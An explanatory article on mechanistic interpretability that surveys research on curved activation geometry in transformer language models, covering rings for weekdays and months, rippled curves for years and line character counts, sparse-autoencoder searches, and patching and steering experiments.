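# Curved geometry of model activations: rings, paths and graph shapes in transformer language models

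## What activation vectors are and how a shape is seen in them

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Nearly all current ones are transformers, a type of neural network. As a transformer processes a text, it produces a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each word or part of a word. Researchers can record these vectors, treat each one as a point in space, and look at how the points are arranged. For some families of words, the points form an orderly shape. The months of the year form a closed loop, for example, and the years of the twentieth century form a curved line. The study of these shapes is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations.

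### Inside a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector for each token in a table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a mid-sized model. Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of parallel attention heads. For each token, a head computes a weight for that token and for every earlier one, then uses those weights to carry information from the other positions to the current one. The second part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the MLP's neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a rough division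 of labour in which attention moves and combines information across positions while MLPs transform it and retrieve stored facts.

Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what was there. If h is a token's vector on entering a layer, then, leaving aside a rescaling step,

h′ = h + Attention(h), and h″ = h′ + MLP(h′),

where the attention term also draws on the vectors of earlier tokens. After ten layers the vector equals the starting vector plus everything that ten layers of heads and MLPs have added. This running total is the residual stream, and an activation is its value for one token at one layer. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

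The word "Monday" therefore starts with the same table entry in two different sentences but ends with a different activation in each. The heads have added different information in each sentence, so no single vector represents Monday.

An activation in a mid-sized model has several thousand entries, so it is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. Distances and angles work there as they do on paper, but nobody can picture the space, and its axes mean little. A neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, though it would be convenient, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) remark in *Toy Models of Superposition*, if each neuron matched one recognisable feature of the input. There is even less reason to look at single entries in the residual stream because, as Barez and colleagues explain, no operation there singles out individual coordinates. Researchers instead look for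 directions, planes and curved surfaces that involve all the coordinates.

### Centroids and principal components

One activation of "Monday" reflects the weekday, the rest of the sentence, the position in the text and much else. To isolate the weekday, researchers average activations over many prompts. The average for one concept is called its centroid, and its meaning depends on which prompts are grouped together. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) group prompts by answer, so "What is two days after Monday?" and "What is three days after Sunday?" both count towards Wednesday. Grouping prompts by the day they mention would give different centroids.

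Principal component analysis (PCA) then makes it possible to plot the points. It subtracts their mean, finds the direction along which they spread most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Each direction is called a component and accounts for a share of the total variance.

A small artificial case shows what the method recovers. Take a space of 4,096 dimensions, a centre m, and two directions u and v of length one at right angles to each other. Number the months from 0 for January to 11 for December, and place month k at

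x(k) = m + cos(30°·k) u + sin(30°·k) v.

In this example, each month's vector is m + cos(θ)u + sin(θ)v, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors and θ starts at 0° in January and increases by 30° each month. This puts January at m + u, April at m + v and July at m − u. Written out as lists of 4,096 numbers, the twelve vectors show no visible pattern. Over the twelve months, the cosines and the sines each sum to zero, so m is the mean. The squared cosines sum to 6, the squared sines to 6, and the products of cosine and sine to 0. The variance is therefore 6/12, or one half, along each of u and v, and zero in every direction perpendicular to both. PCA returns two components with half the variance each, and there is no variance in the other 4,094 dimensions. Plotted on those two components, the months form a regular twelve-sided polygon in calendar order, even though PCA uses neither their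 names nor their order.

PCA finds the plane spanned by u and v and the arrangement of the months within it, but not u and v themselves. The variance is one half in every direction within the plane, so PCA can return any perpendicular pair of directions in it. The plot's orientation is therefore arbitrary, and January may appear at the top or on the left, with the months running clockwise or anticlockwise.

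If noise shifts each coordinate of a single activation by a random amount of about 0.05, then over 4,096 coordinates the activation ends up about √4,096 × 0.05 = 3.2 units from its noise-free position, on a ring whose radius is 1. Averaging over 100 prompts reduces the error to about 0.32. This is why researchers plot centroids, but the plots should be read with some care, because individual activations can be widely scattered even when their averages form a crisp ring.

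In real models, a shape may not fit in two or three principal components. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, averaged the activations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for each number of characters since the last line break, from 1 to 150, and needed six components to capture 95% of the variance of those averages. PCA also orders components by variance, so the first ones don't always show the shape best. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, usually saw their circles best in the second and third components, because the first tracked how strongly the feature was active. A two-dimensional plot also leaves out any structure in other dimensions. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, replotted month and weekday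 loops in three dimensions and found that they also bend in the third. PCA can also produce curves that come more from the method than from the model.

### One concept, one direction

Much of interpretability relies on a simpler picture, the linear representation hypothesis, in which each concept has its own direction in activation space. An activation is approximately a sum of these directions, each scaled by the strength of its concept. Projecting an activation onto a direction measures that concept's strength, and adding more of the direction increases it. The idea goes back to word vectors in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landed near "queen", and Elhage and colleagues gave it its current form. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counts five papers using the phrase by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025.

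Lee and colleagues also distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses are single directions, from a weak one, in which some are. Counterexamples can refute the strong version, and their list of counterexamples includes rings. They doubt that the weak version deserves to be called a hypothesis, because it is nearly impossible to refute.

No single direction in the ring's plane puts the months in calendar order, because the projection rises for half the year and falls for the other half. In the example, projecting onto u gives each month the cosine of its angle, so February and December get the same number. Tilting u by 5° towards v gives twelve different numbers, but the months from highest to lowest then begin January, February, December, March, November. Projections onto two different directions in the plane, such as u and v, are enough to identify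 the month.

This is a mild departure from the hypothesis. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah points out that the hypothesis, as usually stated, combines two claims. The first is that features are one-dimensional. The second is that they behave linearly, meaning that features combine by adding their vectors and a feature grows stronger as its vector is scaled up. Olah considers the second claim much deeper, and a ring can satisfy it. The ring lies in a two-dimensional plane, and other features can be added to it without disturbing it. Each month still has its own direction, from the centre of the ring to that month, although the calendar as a whole has no single direction. A detector for March alone would need only March's direction.

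Engels and colleagues give a test for whether a ring is a single two-dimensional feature or just two ordinary features, a cosine and a sine, that happen to occur together. A two-dimensional feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of places might be, or into parts that are never active at the same time, as with breeds of dog. A ring's coordinates are not independent, since a month's cosine fixes its sine up to a sign, and both are nonzero for most months. Real activations never meet these definitions exactly, so in practice the test measures how reducible a feature is, and the case for calling a ring one feature is a matter of degree.

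A linear regression can predict a quantity accurately from activations even when the quantity's values lie along a curve, because a curve can advance steadily in one direction while winding through several others. For example, one regression on Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect, yet Gurnee and colleagues found that the counts lie along a twisting curve.

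### Manifolds, rings, open curves and graph shapes

The general term for these shapes is manifold, meaning a curve or surface in activation space that a family of activations lies on or near. Modell and colleagues treat a concept as a set of values with distances between them, and assume that nearby values have nearby activations and that different values have different activations. The activations must then have the same topology as the concept. An interval of values gives a curve with two ends, a circle gives a loop, and separate values give separate points. The assumption doesn't determine the exact shape, so a loop may be stretched, buckled or twisted.

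A ring is an arrangement of values in cyclic order around a closed loop, so December is next to January just as June is next to July. An open curve also keeps its values in order, but its first and last values are not neighbours. Distance on a curved shape can be measured in a straight line or along the curve. In the worked example, January and July are 2 units apart in a straight line and about 3.14 along the circle. Only the distance along the circle grows in proportion to the number of months between two points.

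A closed curve can pass through any seven points in any order, including the seven weekday centroids. Wurgaft and colleagues fit a smooth curve through the centroids after reducing the activations to 64 dimensions with PCA. The centroids support calling the shape a ring to the extent that neighbouring days lie closer together than distant ones. To check whether activations also fill the gaps between centroids, Olah suggests looking for an activation for "midnight on Tuesday" that falls between Tuesday and Wednesday.

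Activations can also be arranged like a graph, which is a set of nodes joined in pairs by edges. The nodes need not have a single order, since one node may have three or four neighbours. The activations of joined nodes lie near each other, so a square grid of nodes appears as a sheet. Rings and open curves are the special cases where the graph is a cycle or a chain.

### Two senses of path

The claim that a model represents a sequence as a path can mean two things. One is a path through concepts, such as Monday to Sunday laid out along a curve. Each point on it is an average over many prompts, and the order comes from the calendar, so no text has to mention the days in that order. The other is a path through the successive tokens of one text, with one activation per token, in reading order. In "The shop shuts on Monday and opens on Thursday", this token path passes near two weekdays, with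 other words in between, but it doesn't have to follow the weekday ring. Token paths have been studied for longer. Barez and colleagues trace them to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 applied PCA to the internal states of a small recurrent network, an older design that processes words one at a time, and followed how the state moved through a sentence.

When a prompt is a walk through a graph, its activations give both a token path and an arrangement of concepts. The path follows the activations in token order, and the arrangement consists of the centroids found by averaging the activations of each node's word. A smooth curve of centroids is still not evidence that activations move smoothly from token to token in an ordinary paragraph, or vice versa.

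### Observing, intervening and using

The methods described so far only record activations. An intervention changes an activation partway through the model's run and lets the remaining layers continue from there. In patching, the researcher replaces an activation, or only its part within some plane, with the value from another prompt or the point for a chosen label, then compares the output before and after. If the prompt concerns Monday and the patch inserts Thursday's position on the ring, an answer that moves by three days is evidence that later layers depend on that position. In steering, the researcher moves the activation gradually and records the output at each step. The path is often a straight line from h₀ to h₁, through the points (1 − t)·h₀ + t·h₁ as t goes from 0 to 1. On a ring, such a line cuts across the middle, where activations seldom occur naturally, so Wurgaft and colleagues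 also steer along the fitted curve and compare the outputs.

Interventions are necessary because a model may not use the information that researchers can extract from its activations. The usual extraction tool is a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to predict some property from activations. A successful probe shows only that the property is present, and later layers may never use much of what the residual stream carries. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies transformers that count objects in images. It reports final-layer positions where a probe reads the count accurately although patching no longer affects the prediction. It also reports middle-layer positions where patching flips the prediction although probes recover little. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares the features that a probe relies on with those that drive the model's behaviour.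 Removing the features common to both changed the output far more than removing equally many that only the probe relied on. A shape can also be present in activations without affecting the output. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work by Michael Hanna and others on GPT-2, in which the numbers from 0 to 100 lay along a U-shaped curve that had no causal role. However, an intervention that has no effect doesn't prove that the model ignores the information, since it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

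A claim that a model "has" a ring of months thus raises three questions, and each needs its own evidence. The first is whether the ring is there, which recorded activations can show, provided that checks confirm the plotting method did not create it. The second is why it is there, which requires explaining how training or the prompt puts some activations close together and others far apart. The third is whether the model uses it, which requires moving the activations and testing whether the output changes accordingly.

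## Rings of weekdays and months in trained models

In 2024 Engels and colleagues reported that the days of the week and the months form rings in two language models, OpenAI's GPT-2 small and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B. Earlier researchers had found circles inside small networks trained only on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Engels and colleagues searched through a model's features instead of picking seven words in advance and plotting their average activations, so they needed a criterion for what to look for.

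### A test for two-dimensional features

Their criterion was the test for reducible features, which has an exact form. A feature f assigns a point in a space of one or more dimensions to every input on which it is active, and over many inputs these points have some distribution p. The feature is reducible if a rotation R and a shift c can divide its coordinates into two groups, a and b,

R·f + c = (a, b),

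so that one of two conditions holds. Either the groups are statistically independent,

p(a, b) = p(a)·p(b),

or the distribution is a mixture of two parts that do not overlap, one of them flat,

p(a, b) = w·q(a)·δ(b) + (1 − w)·r(a, b).

The symbol δ(b) means that b is zero for every point in the first part, which holds a share w of the points. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can make either condition hold.

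In practice, two numbers measure how close a feature comes to each condition. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b), taken over all rotations,

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing a reveals about b. It is zero when the two are independent, so a low S means that the feature splits easily. In two dimensions Engels and colleagues tried 1,000 angles and estimated the information at each from a 40-by-40 grid of counts. The ε-mixture index is

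M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε·√E[(v·f + c)²] ), taken over all directions v and offsets c.

M is the largest share of the points that a thin straight band can cover, at any angle and position. The band's half-width is ε = 0.1 times the typical distance of the points from its centre line. A high M suggests a mixture, so a good candidate for an irreducible feature has a high S and a low M.

For example, if seven equally common weekdays sit at the corners of a regular heptagon, a thin band can cover at most two corners, so M is 2/7, or about 0.29. Two ordinary features that never fire together, each on its own axis and equally common, would have an M of at least 0.5, because a band along either axis covers half the points. S is 1.95 bits for the heptagon and zero for a bell-shaped cloud.

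Taken literally, the definition classifies seven sharp points as a mixture, because a line through two of them contains two-sevenths of the distribution. Only a ring with points all the way round would avoid this classification. Engels and colleagues remark that continuity would lower the mixture index further. The definitions are also purely statistical, so a feature can pass the test whether or not the model uses it.

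### Why a dictionary spreads a ring over many vectors

An activation combines many features at once, and a plot of all of a layer's activations would bury any ring. The search therefore begins with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each activation x as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

The coefficients z cannot be negative, and nearly all of them are zero for any one activation. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty that grows with the number of nonzero coefficients. Researchers usually interpret each dictionary vector d as one concept, in keeping with the linear representation hypothesis.

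A ring does not fit that reading because of the penalty. Two perpendicular vectors span the ring's plane, but with non-negative coefficients they reach only the quarter of it between them. A constant offset can move the ring into that quarter, but most points then need both vectors. Using more vectors reduces the penalty. If n vectors are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 and only the nearest one is used for each point, every point needs just one nonzero coefficient. The worst error is then sin(180°/n), which is 0.31 for ten vectors and 0.09 for thirty-six.

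Engels and colleagues saw this on artificial data. A sparse autoencoder with two dictionary vectors used both, plus an offset, for every point on a circle. With ten, it spread them round the circle and used only some at a time. No direction on a uniform circle is special, so those ten vectors correspond to nothing in particular. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) likewise reports that extra, more rarely active vectors slightly lower the loss on a toy circle. A sparse autoencoder may therefore use dictionary vectors to cover a ring more finely instead of representing rarer features.

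### The search and its results

Neighbouring vectors on a ring point in similar directions, and the search relies on this. After training the sparse autoencoder, it has three steps:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between dictionary vectors (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) and group similar vectors into clusters.
2. Choose one cluster, set the coefficients of all other vectors to zero, and rebuild every activation that uses at least one vector in the cluster. This isolates the cluster's contribution.
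3. Run PCA on the rebuilt activations and look at the planes formed by successive components, either by eye or with the two indices.

The procedure almost exactly recovered two circles in separate planes from artificial data. Engels and colleagues then took an existing dictionary of about 25,000 vectors for layer 7 of GPT-2, divided it into 1,000 clusters and looked at roughly half of them. For Mistral 7B they trained their own dictionaries of 65,536 vectors, which were too large for the same clustering algorithm. Instead, they linked each vector to its two most similar ones, dropped links with a cosine below 0.5 and treated each connected group as a cluster. Seven vectors spaced evenly around a flat ring would pass that threshold, since neighbours would be 51.4° apart and have a cosine of 0.62. Layer 8 gave about 2,700 clusters, and they inspected about 2,000.

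In GPT-2, the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century each form a clear ring, arranged in order. Mistral has rings for weekdays and months, which also contain a few other words. "Weekend" lies between Saturday and Sunday, and the seasons lie among the months, with "winter" between December and January.

The first principal component tracks how strongly a cluster is active, and points with stronger activity lie further from the centre of the circle. Engels and colleagues therefore suggest that the shape is closer to a cone than to a ring. A plot of the second and third components shows the cone viewed along its axis.

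The researchers had already picked out the GPT-2 cases by eye when they scored all 1,000 clusters, so the scores test the indices more than the rings. Ranked by S·(1 − M), averaged over several PCA planes, weekdays came 9th, months 28th and years 15th. Another reasonable way of combining the two indices ranked them 8th, 105th and 12th. These are high ranks among 1,000, but in the first ranking eight clusters that the researchers had not singled out scored higher than weekdays. A high score is a reason to look at a cluster, but somebody still has to work out what the cluster represents.

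Engels and colleagues could interpret few of the other clusters. They were puzzled to find no obviously interesting and clearly irreducible features in Mistral apart from weekdays and months. They offer four possible explanations: they failed to interpret some high-scoring clusters, most such features need more than two dimensions, the clustering missed them, or few exist.

### Do sparse autoencoders capture the rings?

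Later work makes the clustering a plausible cause. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a dictionary can represent a curved shape. It captures the shape if a small fixed group of vectors can rebuild every point on it, using no more vectors than the number of dimensions the shape occupies. It tiles the shape if different vectors cover different stretches. In the extreme form of tiling, which they call shattering, the sets of vectors active on different stretches hardly overlap. In the form they call dilution, the sets overlap heavily and no small group can rebuild the whole shape.

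To see which of these happens in practice, they trained five types of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. They collected activations for concepts such as weekdays, colours, ages and temperatures. For each shape, they then added dictionary vectors one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of vectors exceeded the shape's own number of dimensions, then levelled off, which indicates dilution. For weekdays, individual vectors responded selectively to particular days. The sum of the vectors preserves the ring, but someone reading the dictionary entry by entry would find only detectors for separate days.

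That makes grouping the entries important, and here Bhalla and colleagues disagree with the earlier method. They took the three most relevant vectors for each of weekdays, colours and temperatures, and asked which measure of similarity would sort the nine into their three families. Cosine similarity failed. Two measures of how the vectors fire worked best. One is the probability that one vector is active given that another is. The other comes from the Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets. Write sᵢ = 1 if vector i is active and −1 if it is not, and fit

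p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ ).

The terms hᵢ account for how often each vector fires. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the remaining dependence between two vectors. It is positive if they tend to fire together and negative if one tends not to fire when the other does. A detector for Monday and one for Thursday may point in quite different directions and almost never fire on the same token, but their strong negative coupling still puts them in the same family.

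The Ising method, applied to a whole dictionary, recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

This is fair evidence that searching by cosine similarity can miss curved features, but it doesn't show how many the first search missed. The comparison used only nine vectors from one model, and cosine clustering did find the weekdays in both GPT-2 and Mistral. Bhalla and colleagues describe their approach as a workaround, because many dictionary vectors respond to several things at once and blur the groups.

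### Uneven spacing and empty gaps

Rings in trained models are less regular than the worked examples. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) measured the angles between neighbouring weekday centroids in Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences that give a time and a day. The angles ranged from 44° to 60°, whereas even spacing would make each one 51.4°.

The order of the days around the ring is much more consistent than their spacing. There are 360 closed routes through seven points. For every ring that Gupta and colleagues fitted in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, the shortest of these routes visited the days in calendar order. In Llama, this held at every layer they tested from 2 to 28.

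*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the rings to how often words occur near each other. In word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector, "May" sits out of place among the months because it is also a verb, and the paper leaves it out when computing the principal components. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, a prompt that begins "The month of the year is" removes the ambiguity, and the arrangement of the months becomes more nearly circular from layer to layer.

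Most of the circumference is empty, which is a larger departure from a true ring. Engels and colleagues noted that the days cluster at the corners of a heptagon and the months at the corners of a dodecagon, with nothing between neighbours except words such as "weekend". They found that adding "very early" or "very late" moves a day slightly towards its neighbour, but Gupta and colleagues measured such shifts in Llama 3.1 8B at no more than about 6°.

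Gupta and colleagues also looked for activations in the gaps using 49,678 excerpts of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. At first, activations for the same day scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 of a radius apart, so the clusters were indistinct. The researchers then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven resulting activations. The scatter fell to 0.23 of a radius, and seven separate clusters appeared. Most of the original scatter therefore came from the preceding text, which shifts all seven days together and hardly rotates the ring. This is expected if other features add their own vectors to the weekday's, as the linear picture supposes.

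The ring was also local. At tokens after the weekday, its radius shrank to roughly a tenth of what it had been.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays are better described as seven discrete states arranged in a circle than as a continuous ring. Similarly, in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) do not claim that the model contains a true smooth manifold, since their data are finite and clustered. They treat the curve they fit through the points as a useful approximation.

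### Which models have the rings

By late 2026 researchers had reported rings of weekdays, months or both in models from five developers, including GPT-2 small and XL, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, and members of Google's Gemma-4 and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5 families. Llama 3.1 8B is by far the most studied. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes circular geometry in that model at the token that names the day or month, and the studies by Bhalla, Gupta, Oozeer and their colleagues all use it too. Several of the 2026 confirmations therefore come from a single model.

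The best evidence from larger models comes from *Context Is King* (David and Fomin, 2026), which covers eight models, the largest being Gemma-4 31B and Qwen-3.5 27B. David and Fomin took the activation at the last token of the prompt, three-quarters of the way through the layers, and averaged it over many questions to get a centroid for each word. Their score is the rank correlation between the distances between centroids and the number of steps between the words on the calendar, and it equals 1 if the two orderings agree completely. Weekdays, months and clock hours scored about 0.6 to 0.8. Signs of the zodiac scored only about 0.3, and musical notes scored below zero because their natural order, by pitch, is a line.

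David and Fomin then told the models that a scrambled order of days had replaced the normal calendar. In Gemma-4 31B, the centroids moved into the new order, scoring 0.87 against it and −0.03 against the calendar, averaged over ten scrambles. The calendar order was still present at the weekday token, and the new order emerged only towards the end of the sentence. Smaller models adapted less, and Qwen-3.5 9B kept the calendar ring. The calendar ring seems to be a default that a capable model can override, so a report of one needs to specify the prompt and the token as well as the model.

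### Rings without arithmetic

An obvious use for a ring of weekdays or months is counting forward through them, and Engels and colleagues tested three models on this task. One set of 49 prompts asked for the day one to seven days after each weekday, as in "Two days from Monday is". Another set of 144 asked for the month one to twelve months after each month. The model's answer was the day or month to which it gave the highest probability.

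| | Weekdays, correct out of 49 | Months, correct out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from random guessing | 7 | 12 |

In many but not all layers of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the activations at the day or month named in the question form a ring in the first two principal components. Yet both models scored far better on months than on weekdays, and they made different kinds of errors. Mistral's answer was one day too early in 13 of its 18 weekday errors and one month too early in 17 of its 19 month errors. It got all seven of the "seven days from" questions wrong, although the answer is the day already named. Llama's weekday errors look more like a bias toward certain days than a miscount, since 18 of its 20 wrong answers were Tuesday or Thursday. Neither model could do the same sums in bare notation, such as 5 + 3 (mod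 7), so what they had learned about the calendar did not extend to modular addition in general.

The original search found its clearest weekday and month rings in GPT-2, yet GPT-2 answered the weekday and month questions at about chance level. Its rings may help with some other prediction, or with none. But in Mistral and Llama, Engels and colleagues used patching to get direct evidence that the answers depend on the ring.

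## Open curves for years, numbers and character counts

Years have an order but do not form a cycle. Karkada and colleagues describe the shape of the twentieth-century years in GPT-2 as an open loop, although the years look like a ring in a flat plot. The researchers found this shape in both word embeddings and a language model. Each principal component of the embeddings rises and falls like a wave across the years, with the slowest and largest waves in the first components. A plot of the first two components therefore shows a simple open loop, and adding a third reveals ripples. A linear probe can still recover the year from these components, and its accuracy improves as it uses more of them.

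The best-understood open curve comes from a less obvious quantity, the number of characters in a line of text.

### Breaking lines at a fixed width

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width, so a model predicting such text has to predict where each line ends. Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model receives each token as a code number that does not indicate the token's length in characters. It has to count the characters in the current line, infer the width limit from earlier lines, subtract the count from the limit, and compare the result with the length of the next word.

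One prompt has a limit of 50 characters per line, and its last line stops at 42, just before the word "aluminum". Adding that word and its leading space would bring the line to 51 characters, so a line break should come first. Haiku gives the line break a probability of 0.79. If the next word is "tin" instead, it fits, because the line reaches only 46 characters. For larger tests, the researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and put them back at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line.

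### The curve of character counts

The six-dimensional curve of centroids for character counts from 1 to 150 looks like a coil in its first three principal components and a more complicated twist in the next three. Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the curve through a learned dictionary similar to a sparse autoencoder, in which ten features track the count. Each feature is active over one stretch of the curve, such as roughly 35 to 55 characters for one and 45 to 65 for another. Two features are active for most counts, and their relative strengths show where the count falls between them. The stretches widen as the count grows.

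Activations rebuilt from these ten features alone follow almost the same curve, with slight kinks. Dictionaries of different sizes contained features covering very similar stretches of the curve. In this case a larger dictionary did not simply cut the curve into finer pieces, although some features split by line width.

The ripples show up in the cosine similarity between centroids. Neighbouring counts have similar vectors, more distant counts have negative similarity, and still more distant ones have positive similarity again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing.

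Two interventions tested whether the model uses the curve. In the first, the researchers set the part of the activation in the count subspace to zero at one early layer, and removed random subspaces of the same size for comparison. Removing the count subspace had a large effect on prediction error only where the next token was a line break. In the second, they changed the count in the "aluminum" prompt from 42 to some other value c:

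a′ = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c,

where a is the original activation and μ_c is the centroid for count c. They did this at three adjacent early layers and at the last two tokens, adjusting the second-to-last token's count to match. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. Together these results are good evidence that later layers read the count from this subspace.

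### Why ripples help

Suppose a model has to represent 150 counts as distinct vectors no longer than 1. This limit is realistic because transformers rescale activations before each layer uses them, so the model gains little by making vectors longer. If the counts are evenly spaced on a straight line from −1 to 1, neighbouring counts are only about 0.013 apart (2/149). Spacing them about 1.8° apart along three-quarters of a circle of radius 1 increases the gap to about 0.031.

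Now add a second, faster circle in two more dimensions:

x(k) = (cos 1.8°k, sin 1.8°k, cos 9°k, sin 9°k) / √2.

Every vector still has length 1, but neighbouring counts are now 0.113 apart, more than eight times as far as on the line. The fast circle repeats every 40 counts, so 10 and 50 coincide on it, but the slow circle keeps them 0.83 apart. Noise that moves a vector 0.05 units along the curve causes an error of less than half a count, compared with nearly four counts on the straight line. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would put any two counts 1.41 apart, but would take 150 dimensions instead of four.

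Ringing appears in this example too. The cosine similarity of two counts d apart is

½(cos 1.8°d + cos 9°d),

which falls from 1 at d = 0 to −0.10 at d = 20, then climbs back to 0.65 at d = 40. The rebound is so strong because the example has only two frequencies.

Gurnee and colleagues give a more general argument for the ripples. Ideally, the vector for each count would be similar to those for nearby counts and perpendicular to all the others, which is easy with one dimension per count. With only a few dimensions, the best approximation is a rippled curve. Ripples also appeared in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest. Both demonstrations used closed loops to avoid complications at the ends. They suggest that ripples can be expected wherever many ordered values share a few dimensions,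 but they don't show that training gave Haiku its curve for this reason. Karkada and colleagues derive the ripples in years from how often words occur together. Their derivation doesn't directly cover character counts, because the counts don't appear as words in the text.

### How attention heads detect the end of the line

At line-break tokens, a similar curve represents the width of the line that just ended. Some attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare the two curves. An attention head multiplies the current token's vector by one matrix to get a query, and an earlier token's vector by another to get a key. The larger their dot product, the more the head attends to the earlier token. The two matrices can therefore rotate one curve relative to the other before the comparison.

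A flat circle shows why this helps. Let each character correspond to an angle θ, and let the head turn the count forward by r characters. For count i and width k,

query = (cos θ(i + r), sin θ(i + r)), key = (cos θk, sin θk),

and the dot product is cos θ(i + r − k). It peaks when k − i = r, that is, when r characters remain, whatever the line width. If both quantities lay on straight lines, the dot product would just be a multiple of i·k, which has no peak near the end of a line.

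In Haiku's residual stream, the directions for character count and line width match best when the two numbers are equal, but Gurnee and colleagues report a maximum cosine similarity of only about 0.25. After a boundary head applies its query and key matrices, the maximum is close to 1, and each count matches best with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the line break when the current line is nearly full. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such structure.

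One boundary head is not enough to determine how many characters remain, because its output is similar for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Haiku sums the outputs of several boundary heads with different offsets, which forms a new curve for the number of characters remaining. Two components capture 92% of this curve's variance. Removing this two-dimensional subspace again mainly affected line-break prediction, and inserting a different remaining count changed the prediction for the "aluminum" prompt.

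About nine-tenths of the way through the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit on the line from words that don't. On real text, a boundary derived from the centroids gave an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a random line-break position scores higher than a random position without a break 91% of the time.

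The character count also comes from several heads. Heads in the first layer attend to the last line break for a set number of tokens and then spread their attention over recent tokens. This gives a rough token count, which they convert to characters at about four per token and adjust for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output lies roughly along a straight ray, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

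Gurnee and colleagues used this account to design a text that would disrupt the model's line-break prediction. They noticed that some counting heads also attend to "@@", a marker in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line length drew the heads' attention and disrupted the prediction. Of 180 two-character strings they tried, most had only a moderate effect. The few that caused substantial disruption were mostly code delimiters such as ">>" and "||". Strings that diverted more attention tended to lower the probability of a line break more.

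### The same curve in open-weight models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (February 2026) looked for the curve in models that anyone can download. T-Tech wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, measured how often each model predicted the line breaks, and trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the character count.

| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best layer for the probe | R² | Variance in three components |
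|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% across four sizes | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

Llama 3.1 8B gave an R² of 0.791 at layer 5. In most of these models, the counts lie in order along a smooth curve. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, dictionary features again peak at different positions along the line and together rebuild most of the curve.

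GPT-2 did not have a clean curve. Its largest version, GPT-2 XL, predicted 19.7% of line breaks, far fewer than the smaller Pythia 410M. T-Tech suggests that the training text matters more here than model size. Across the models tested, the best layer was later than in Haiku. It was never one of the first two layers, and in Gemma 3 4B it was layer 18. The coil was usually clean only in the first three components, and the next three lacked the clear twist seen in Haiku.

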